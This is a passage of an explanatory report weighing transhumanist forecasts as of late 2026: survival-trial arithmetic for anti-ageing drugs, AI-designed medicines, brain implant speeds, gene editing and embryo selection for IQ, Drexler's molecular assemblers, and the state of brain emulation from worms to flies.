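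Clocks also give conflicting results. In a two-year American trial of 220 healthy adults, some ate normally and the others tried to eat 25 per cent less, but managed only about 12 per cent. On one clock, the dieters appeared to age 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, while two others showed no change. Nobody knows which clock was right, because it is too early to compare how long the two groups live.

Mice allow a better test because researchers already know which drugs lengthen their lives. Afshar (2026), in *Scientists find ways to extend mice’s lives*, describes a study of male mice that received one of four such drugs or 60 per cent of the usual food. After eight months, long before survival began to differ, a machine-learning model could tell treated mice from untreated ones by the small molecules in their tissues. If the same pattern of molecules appeared in mice on a new drug, researchers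 would have a reason to test that drug further. Scientists know of no drug that slows ageing in people, so they have nothing to calibrate a clock against.

The history of medicine gives another reason for caution. Griffin mentions a 2026 trial of a drug that lowers the level of a particle in the blood that predicts heart disease. The drug cut that level by about 78 per cent, but the patients had just as many heart attacks as before.

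### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, predicted in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He imagined millions of copies of an AI cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner designing experiments, directing laboratory work and inventing new tools as well as analysing data. He thought the likely results included cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He said escape velocity might follow, but stressed that biology might not allow it.

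Amodei called a doubling of life expectancy to about 150 "on trend", because life expectancy had already nearly doubled in the twentieth century. The comparison is misleading, as he partly acknowledged, because most of the earlier gain came from saving children and young adults. If adult death rates double with every eight years of age, medicine would have to divide all of them by more than 400 to raise life expectancy from 80 to 150.

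His broader claim is harder to dismiss, because he anticipated the objection that experiments are slow. He argued that trials take years largely because most drugs barely work, and that trials of a very effective one can give clear results quickly, as they did for the Covid vaccines. He also thought the most important thing the field lacked might be a reliable measure of ageing.

One way to test the claim is to ask how long a survival trial must last. Suppose a trial enrols 4,000 people aged 70, each with a 2 per cent chance of dying within a year, and treats half of them. Researchers want a 90 per cent chance of detecting the treatment's effect at the usual standard of evidence.

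If the treatment immediately halves the risk of death, giving people the risk of someone about eight years younger, the trial needs about 90 deaths in total to detect the effect. That takes roughly a year and a half, so Amodei is right that a spectacular treatment would show its effect quickly.

A treatment that slows ageing takes much longer to test because its benefit starts at zero and builds gradually. Suppose it halves the rate at which the risk of death rises from the age of 70. The treated group's risk would be only 4 per cent lower than the others' after one year and about 20 per cent lower after five. A trial of 4,000 people would need about nine years. A trial ten times as large would still need more than four, however intelligent its designers were.

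Real trials are usually closer to the second case. The largest trial of semaglutide in people without diabetes followed 17,604 overweight patients with heart disease for more than three years. Deaths were 19 per cent lower in the treated group, about the same reduction as being two and a half years younger. This is an excellent result for a drug, but far smaller than the effect people would need to live to 150.

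Even the spectacular treatment would need a longer trial before anyone could rely on it. The female mice that went without rapamycin showed a benefit for a year, a large part of a mouse's life, before it vanished. A human trial that stopped after 18 months would miss a similar loss of benefit.

A good ageing clock could cut these times, but researchers must validate it first. That requires at least one trial long enough to show that people whose clocks slow down die later, so a clock can shorten only the trials that come after it.

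AI could also choose better treatments to test, run far more trials at once, or find old data on people who took a promising drug for some other reason. But a trial that follows people from age 70 to 75 would still take five years. If an AI as capable as Amodei imagines arrived in 2027, researchers could complete one careful survival trial by 2036, or perhaps two in sequence. He may be right about 50 years of discoveries in a decade, but most of them could still lack evidence that they lengthen life.

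### Drugs that AI designed

AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and to design a drug, rentosertib, against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company began testing the drug in people about two and a half years after starting the project, when four or more is normal. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Human testing up to that result took about three years, longer than the discovery had.

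Rentosertib may also be relevant to ageing, because the protein it blocks is involved in several processes that go wrong with age. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six clocks based on blood proteins gave younger readings in treated patients. But these patients were seriously ill, and a drug that heals the lungs would probably make their blood look healthier even if it had no effect on ageing. A trial in healthy older people could separate the two effects.

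Few other drugs of this kind have got far enough to judge. A 2024 review found that 21 of 24 molecules discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four had succeeded, which is about average. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. AI has become good at designing molecules that do what chemists want, but deciding what a molecule should do still depends on understanding the disease.

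Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, comes closest to a finished success. Two American companies designed it mainly with physics simulations and some machine learning, and it succeeded in large final-stage trials in 2025. That year, the AI drug company Recursion dropped its treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm promising early scans.

### What to look for by 2036

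The best evidence that radical life extension was on track would be a randomised trial of ordinary people aged about 70, in which a treatment halved deaths from all causes and kept them halved for five years. This would be a good milestone because anyone can count deaths, people can't improve the result by training for it, and a treatment for one disease could hardly achieve it, since no single disease causes half of all deaths at that age.

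Halving death rates is also a suitable threshold, because escape velocity requires them to fall by about 8.3 per cent a year, which halves them every eight years. Sustaining that would take another treatment as good as this one about every eight years, indefinitely. One success would not prove that another would follow, but if there is none by the end of 2036, both Kurzweil's and de Grey's current dates will have proved wrong.

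The trial has to start by about 2031 to finish by then, and experiments in mice should give some indication of its prospects before that. If several laboratories double the remaining life of ordinary middle-aged mice by 2030, researchers will have a treatment worth trying in people. If the foundation's second trial and others like it again produce only the gains that a strict diet would, researchers will have little reason to expect a halving in people. Kurzweil's earlier date of 2029 is too early for this kind of proof, since a five-year trial that began tomorrow would end in December 2031.

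## Enhancing healthy people: brain implants, genes and nanomachines

Medicine usually tries to give patients a normal ability that they have lost or never had. Transhumanists also want healthy people to go beyond the normal range, and the same treatment can sometimes do both. Erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, brings an anaemic patient back to normal and gives a healthy cyclist extra endurance.

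The line between therapy and enhancement is not always clear. Philosophers discuss two boys who will both grow to about 160 centimetres, one because a brain tumour has left him with too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Injections of the hormone might help both equally. Someone who defines therapy by the cause of a problem would treat only the boy with the tumour, but someone who looks at the result has no reason to treat the boys differently. In 2003 American regulators approved the hormone for some very short children with no known disease.

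Transhumanism is better judged by results, because it predicts what people will be able to do. Anabolic steroids arguably already make healthy people far stronger than the strongest people who don't take them, but nothing yet improves thinking to that degree.

A treatment that restores an ability may do little for people who already have it. In 2023 the decision scientist Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave stimulants, including the attention drug methylphenidate, to 40 healthy adults and asked them to solve puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a bag. The volunteers tried harder on the drugs but made worse choices.

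### How an implant turns brain activity into words

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the most thoroughly documented speech implant. Its user is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 tiny electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speaking. When he tries to talk, the system works in five steps:

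1. The electrodes pick up brief voltage spikes from nearby neurons.
2. A computer measures how many spikes reach each electrode, and how strong the signal is, in slices of 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network, trained on sentences he has already tried to say, turns these measurements into a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English. It does this every 80 milliseconds.
4. Language models find the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
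5. The computer shows the words on a screen and can read them aloud in an imitation of his old voice.

To move a cursor, he imagines moving his right hand, and a separate program turns that activity into speed and direction.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 words per minute. He had managed about six words per minute with a head-controlled mouse.

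The paper also reports more than 99 per cent word accuracy, but this was in tests where he tried to say sentences aloud at about 31 words per minute, not 56. When he mouthed them silently, which took less effort, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In daily use, 53 per cent of his sentences were exactly right without correction. He corrected another 13 per cent and accepted 26 per cent as mostly correct.

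Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has many more users. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part by November 2026, when American regulators let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. According to company figures relayed in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), participants have typed at 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and one moved a cursor at over 10 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. Able-bodied people using a mouse usually manage 8 to 10.

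The academic consortium BrainGate has also tested imagined typing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of two participants reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Nature Asia puts this at 81 per cent of an able-bodied person's speed on a smartphone, which implies an able-bodied speed of 27 words per minute. But *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field, gives 36 words per minute for smartphone typing, which would put the participant at 61 per cent.

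| Method | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | |
| Speech implant, one patient, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words wrong |
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues' patient, 2026 | 56 in daily use | 92% of sentences at least mostly right |
| Neuralink, imagined typing, 2026 | 40 | No published error rate with this figure |
| BrainGate, imagined typing, two patients, 2026 | 22 and about 9 | 1.6% of words wrong for the faster patient |

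The 2023 speech figures come from UCSF's *Brain Implants That Help Paralyzed People Speak Just Broke New Records*, which gives the previous record as 18 words per minute, set in 2021. Speed more than tripled in two years and has hardly changed since, while accuracy has improved greatly. Nordmann criticised a forecast that patients might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020, but the 2021 record was only about a ninth of that speed.

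Some of the improvement comes from the users. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster BrainGate typist, who typed by attempting finger movements he could not make, began at 30 to 40 characters per minute and reached 110 with practice, though the decoder's design stayed the same.

Implants without wires through the skin have yet to be shown to do as well. Card and colleagues' patient depends on a cart of computers and needs about 20 minutes of help each day to connect it. In September Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person to receive its fully implanted device had used it to talk with her grandchildren by phone. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists October 2028 as the completion date of the company's speech trial.

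### What a healthy user would have to gain

A speech implant reads the commands that the brain sends to the mouth. A healthy person's mouth already carries out those commands at 160 words per minute, so even a perfect speech implant would only match ordinary talking. Paradromics still says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects people and machines to become one.

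To count as enhancement, an implant would have to let healthy people do something far better than they could with a keyboard, a microphone and a good AI assistant. Writing 300 words per minute without extra mistakes would qualify, as would remembering a page of text after one reading, if the implant rather than a screen supplied the memory. Neuralink's cursor record of 10 bits per second comes closest to beating healthy people, but it is only slightly above the usual range for a mouse, which costs a few dollars, while the implant requires surgery.

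Faster electrodes may not help people much with output. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people express their decisions at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing or playing video games. If the limit is how fast people think rather than how fast they move, most of the extra capacity of a faster implant would go unused. The estimate may miss thoughts that people never put into words or actions, and nobody knows how much information those contain.

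Devices that send signals into the brain might do more. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's successful attempts, and performance improved by about 35 per cent. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the result does not show that the method would raise a healthy person's memory above normal. A trial in people with excellent memories would test this, but surgeons have no good reason yet to operate on them.

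Safety matters much more for a healthy user, who has less to gain. A 2023 review of BrainGate covered 14 people who had implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. It reported six serious problems linked to the device, roughly one for every five and a half years of use, though none permanently increased anyone's disability. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that risk, but it is hard to justify for a healthy person who would only move a cursor slightly faster.

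A healthy 30-year-old would also want the implant to last for decades. In Card and colleagues' patient, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes still detected activity after 19 months. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who used a much slower, click-based implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures. Seven years is excellent for a patient with a fatal disease, but a healthy user who needed a replacement that often might face five or six operations in a lifetime.

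### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Gene editing began as a treatment for disease, and its successes so far have all been treatments. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had inherited a faulty gene that left his liver unable to clear ammonia from the blood. They had developed the treatment for his particular mutation in about six months, and it was the first gene-editing treatment made for a single patient. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. The treatment altered cells in his liver, so any children he has should not inherit the change.

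The nearest thing to enhancement is an experimental treatment for high cholesterol. A few people are born with a version of the gene *PCSK9* that barely works, and they have very low cholesterol and few heart attacks. In 2025 the American company Verve reported an early trial in patients with high cholesterol or early heart disease. A single infusion that switched the gene off in the liver cut their "bad" cholesterol by about half at the highest dose. If doctors later gave the infusion to healthy 25-year-olds, it would give them protection they weren't born with, much as a vaccine does.

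That method works because one gene has a large effect. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and even the stronger ones probably shift IQ by a few tenths of a point or less. If an average edit added 0.1 points, a gain of 10 points would take 100 edits. Scientists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes the effect, so some of the edits would do nothing. Any variants that matter mainly while the brain is developing would also have to be edited long before adulthood.

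This is why people who hope to enhance intelligence by editing genes look to embryos. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. He had tried to make healthy embryos resistant to HIV, which was more enhancement than therapy. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects people, and they may have missed some cells. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

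Companies are now returning to the idea, at least for disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company testing its technology on cells. The company aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Couples who carry such a gene can usually test several embryos and choose one without it, so editing helps mainly when every embryo is affected. Since 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

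### Choosing the best of ten

Embryo selection means choosing among several embryos produced by IVF, without changing their genes. A company tests each embryo and ranks them by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence. Embryo selection is the only technology in the field that healthy people can already buy in the hope of having cleverer children.

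The expected gain in IQ from implanting the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one is

gain = *i* × √(*R*²/2) × 15

- *i* is how far the best of the group stands above its average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos.
- *R*² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score predicts. The formula halves it because scores vary only about half as much among siblings as in the whole population.
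- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.

Published scores predict very roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the differences in IQ among people of European descent. Companies say their own scores predict more, so the table also shows the result for 16 per cent.

| Share of IQ differences the score predicts | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.0 points | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 per cent | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
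| 16 per cent | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Nucleus advertises a much larger number, a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This is almost certainly the gap between the highest and the lowest, which would require a score that predicted 19 per cent of the differences in IQ. A gap that large between the highest and the average would require 77 per cent, far beyond any existing score. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random can therefore expect to gain about 7 points, half the advertised figure.

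Even the smaller gains in the table are optimistic estimates. Part of a score's predictive power comes from differences between families, since parents with high scores also tend to give their children books and good schools. That part doesn't help in choosing between siblings. If a quarter of the score's effect disappeared within families, the gain of 5.2 points would fall to 3.9. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, many couples never have ten healthy embryos, and the top-ranked embryo may not lead to a birth.

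Parents could also easily end up with the less intelligent child, because siblings' IQs differ a great deal for reasons the score does not capture. With a score that predicts 10 per cent of the differences, the chosen embryo would turn out more intelligent than another of the ten about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the parents chose at random.

Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that fertility doctors and geneticists also urge caution. Others object to the practice even if it works. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that companies such as Herasight pressure parents to make their children compete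 from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford. The inequality would be real, but a gain of 4 or 5 IQ points would be small compared with what rich parents already buy with schools and tutors.

Supporters make a good case that companies can test the scores now instead of waiting decades. They can apply them to adult siblings who have taken IQ tests and check how often the sibling with the higher score also did better on the test. Independent researchers should repeat those checks, because the companies sell the scores.

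Larger gains would need far better scores or more embryos. In 2014 Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos with a nearly perfect score might add 11.5 IQ points, and the best of 100 about 19, so ten times as many embryos would give less than twice the gain. They also considered repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory by turning stem cells from each chosen embryo into eggs and sperm. Five rounds might add as much as 65 points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this in people.

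### Drexler's assembler and Smalley's fingers

Nanomachines are the most ambitious of the three routes, and Kurzweil's picture of the Singularity depends on them. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central device, the molecular assembler, would position reactive molecules so that they bonded exactly where the designer wanted. Chemists mix enormous numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions, whereas an assembler would build one part at a time, like a factory robot. It could in principle make almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

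Assemblers would need to copy themselves because a single one would be too slow to be useful. In *Scientific American* in 2001, the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms every second would take 19 million years to make an ounce of material, which contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms. But if assemblers copied themselves, 60 doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ of them, and together they could make the ounce in less than a thousandth of a second.

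Smalley thought no such machine could exist, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in such a small space. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would not come off at the right moment.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a single tool carries a reactive molecule to the right spot, where an ordinary chemical reaction takes place. He also pointed to ribosomes, which build precise molecules in every living thing without fingers. These parts of the cell read genetic instructions and join amino acids into proteins.

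When Smalley and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley said that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that living things don't use them to make steel or computer chips. He argued that if Drexler's machines needed water, they could make only the sort of thing that life makes, and if they didn't, Drexler had to explain what chemistry they would use. Drexler answered that machines working like ribosomes could build the first tools, and that later machines would need neither water nor enzymes.

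Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler did not defend. In 2003 researchers in Japan also used mechanical force from the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, which would be impossible if atoms always stuck to the tool. But Smalley raised a good question about chemistry. Although the ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow instructions, it does not prove that one can build diamond gears. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler.

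### From drug carriers to nanobots in the brain

Kurzweil expects nanobots to travel through the brain's capillaries in the 2030s and connect people's neurons to computers. Each robot would have to fit inside a capillary, reach the right place, exchange signals with neurons, communicate outside the body, and get power for years without harming its host. Existing devices do some of these things separately.

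Drug carriers are the most successful form of medical nanotechnology. The Covid vaccines used tiny balls of fat to carry genetic instructions into cells, and KJ Muldoon's doctors used similar ones to carry the gene-editing treatment to his liver. They are small enough to pass through any capillary, but they drift with the blood and cannot sense or compute anything.

DNA devices are a little more like machines. Chemists can design strands of DNA that fold themselves into a chosen shape. In 2018 researchers in China and the United States made a DNA tube with a clotting protein inside. The tube can do only one thing, which is to open once when it touches a molecule found on the blood vessels of tumours. In mice, this exposed the protein, which blocked the tumours' blood supply and slowed their growth.

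In December 2025, teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a swimming robot smaller than a grain of salt, with its own computer, sensors and light-powered motor. At about 200 by 300 micrometres, it is still far too large to pass through a brain capillary, which is less than 10 micrometres wide.

The closest thing to Kurzweil's device came from MIT in 2025. Deblina Sarkar and colleagues attached cell-sized electronic chips to living immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the chips through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain, so no surgeon had to open the skull. The researchers then powered the chips with infrared light from outside the head to stimulate neurons. This is a much better sign for Kurzweil than any drug carrier, because it combines three of the abilities he needs. But the chips can't read neurons or carry information back,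 and the immune cells found their way only because the tissue was inflamed.

The number of connections is another obstacle. A Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. To provide one electrode for every thousand neurons, engineers would have to double the number of electrodes more than 16 times. Doing so by the end of 2039 would mean doubling it about every nine and a half months. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. In 2025 Neuralink planned a much faster increase, to more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028.

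No known public programme has a funded, staged plan to build Kurzweil's nanobots. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative has spent more than $40 billion since 2001, mostly on materials, electronics and medicine. In 2006 a National Research Council committee told Congress that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate machines like Drexler's would be, and recommended experiments to find out. Drexler and others published a roadmap the following year that began with DNA and proteins and progressed to more capable machines, but no government funded it as a programme.

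Scientists have nevertheless made progress on the early part of that route. Drexler suggested in 1981 that people could design new proteins and use them to build the first molecular machines. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and his laboratory has made some that fit together like an axle and a wheel, though these assemblies don't yet do useful work.

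### Goals and next milestones

| Field | Goal | Nearest useful milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | Healthy users far outperform the best people without implants | A fully implanted device lets several paralysed people talk at 140 words per minute | One man averages 56, with wires through the skin |
| Editing adults | Healthy people gain a lasting ability or protection that they were not born with | Doctors offer cholesterol editing to people without heart disease or very high cholesterol | Early trials in patients |
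| Editing embryos | Children with abilities well above their parents' range | Researchers correct one disease gene in every cell of an embryo, with no other damage | Laboratory work |
| Choosing embryos | The same, by selection | Independent tests on adult siblings confirm a score that predicts 20 per cent of IQ differences | On sale, with a likely gain of a few points |
| Nanomachines | Billions of devices exchange signals with a healthy brain | A device injected into an animal's blood reads neurons and reports what they did | Chips in mice can stimulate neurons but not read them |

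Reaching the nanomachine milestone would be much stronger evidence that enhancement is coming than reaching the brain implant milestone. Engineers could then access the brain without surgery, which is one of the main reasons healthy people have to refuse an implant. Embryo selection could spread the fastest because clinics already perform IVF, but if parents select an embryo in 2027, the child will be about eight at the end of 2036.

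## Copying or preserving a brain

A simulation of a brain only has to produce the right behaviour, but an emulation has to produce it through the same internal steps as the brain it copies. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, point out that a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent an answer about a childhood event the diary leaves out. An emulation would remember the event if the person did.

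To emulate a particular brain, researchers would have to:

1. preserve it with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place, which kills it;
2. cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope;
3. trace every neuron through the images and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another;
4. work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, and how experience changes it;
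5. run the resulting model on a computer, with a real or simulated body;
6. compare the model with recordings and tests from when the brain was alive.

The last step takes planning, because researchers have to make the recordings before they preserve the brain.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the clearest early attempt to divide this work into milestones. It adopts the rule that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its assumptions and the experiments that could prove them wrong.

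Sandberg and Bostrom's most important assumption is that a brain can be emulated without modelling anything below a certain level of detail. Similarly, a programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what it does with its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation may be impossible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts placed the level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

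| Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A complete scan of a brain | Reached for the worm and the fruit fly |
| Working out function from a scan | Partly reached: models predict some of a fly's responses |
| A full inventory of one nervous system, including how each cell behaves electrically | Not reached, even for the worm |
| An automated system that turns tissue into a working model | Not reached: people still correct the wiring maps |
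| Emulation of a worm | Not reached |
| Emulation of an insect or snail that can learn | Not reached |
| Emulation of a mouse, then a larger mammal, then a person | Not reached |

In 18 years, researchers have made good progress in scanning but have not reached any milestone that requires a copy to behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, where nobody could say how far away success was. AI has since advanced much faster, so clear milestones evidently matter less than money and people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

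### Worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that is one of the most advanced, represents 136 of the neurons in detail and makes a simulated body crawl in zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its developers adjusted the model's synapses until its activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism.

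Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending the predictions to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Part of the difficulty is that a live worm bends and squirms, which makes its neurons hard to follow. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of them at once, so researchers have never had the measurements they need to test the worm's wiring map fairly.

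Fruit flies provide better evidence for the value of wiring maps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that in October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium finished mapping the 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections in an adult fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model with very simple neurons. The model could predict which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming. A separate model of the fly's visual system matched real recordings across dozens of experiments.

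In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the company's video, the fly walks to some food, stops to clean itself and eats. But the brain model only sent commands such as "go forward" or "turn left", through a few neurons that Eon had picked. Existing software for walking moved the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, but Eon's model included none of them. A simple script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

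Eon Systems was more careful in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which explains that the company chose some links between brain and body by hand and that the model largely lacks learning and hormones. Shiu, who now works at Eon, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed tests of success.

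Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a realistic walk proves little. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron output into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, but they call it "biologically meaningless" because the added network did all the learning. They also think a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain, although their paper doesn't report trying one.

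A newer map fills one of the gaps in Eon's model. In September 2026 an international team published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, including the connection between them through the neck. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports a total of 166,700 neurons and says the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A model built on this map could send signals from the eyes to the nerves that move the legs without a borrowed walking program.

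### From a fly to a person

The estimates in the table below are based on scanning every brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres and storing two bytes for each point, which comes to 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) per cubic millimetre. They are also based on a cost of $100 per neuron, the recent figure for young zebrafish, and on the rate at which people worked on the 2026 fly map.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
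|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Image data | 0.2 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes |
| Cost of the wiring map | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Human labour | 37 years | 18,000 years | 23 million years |

Mapping a mouse brain would cost about as much as the largest scientific projects, but mapping a human brain is still far too expensive. The cost per neuron was about $16,500 for the original worm map and has halved roughly every five years since. If that trend continued, a human map would cost $10 billion in about 50 years.

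AI could bring the date forward, since the latest methods for tracing neurons make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds. But mammals' neurons are bigger and more complicated. Mouse cortex has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with about 360 connections per neuron in the fly, so $100 is probably too low for a mouse.

The mouse figure comes from a large American project's 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare wiring with activity in the same animal. But the cube is 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, and many of its neurons connect to others outside it. The largest comparable human sample is 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of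 its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Running the model would be much easier than making the map. A mouse brain model with simple neurons needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, or four to seven AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. A human brain model would need about 4,000 to 9,000 such chips, far fewer than a large AI data centre already has. Moving signals between chips would slow the model down, and more detailed neurons would need more memory, but computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing is therefore of little use in predicting when anyone will copy a brain.

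Recording activity in a living brain is harder. The best methods record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers who want to emulate a mouse or human brain will therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from how they look.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that would instead train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The model might help medical research, but it could predict a brain's activity without copying anyone's wiring, so its success would not show that a person could be emulated.

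### Whether the wiring is enough

The two fly models are the best evidence that a map of the wiring contains most of what matters. The models use crude simulated neurons, yet they predicted the behaviour of real ones. An electron microscope also shows the size of each synapse, and larger synapses are usually stronger, so a scan provides some information about the strength of connections as well as which neurons connect.

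For certain operations on the aorta, surgeons cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake up with their memories. Long-term memories must therefore be stored in something that survives without this activity, which could include proteins inside cells as well as the connections between neurons.

The best opposing evidence comes from the worm. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes than the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons do not touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes neuropeptides, an important class of these chemicals. They also warn that worms rely unusually heavily on this kind of signalling, so the problem may be smaller in a mouse.

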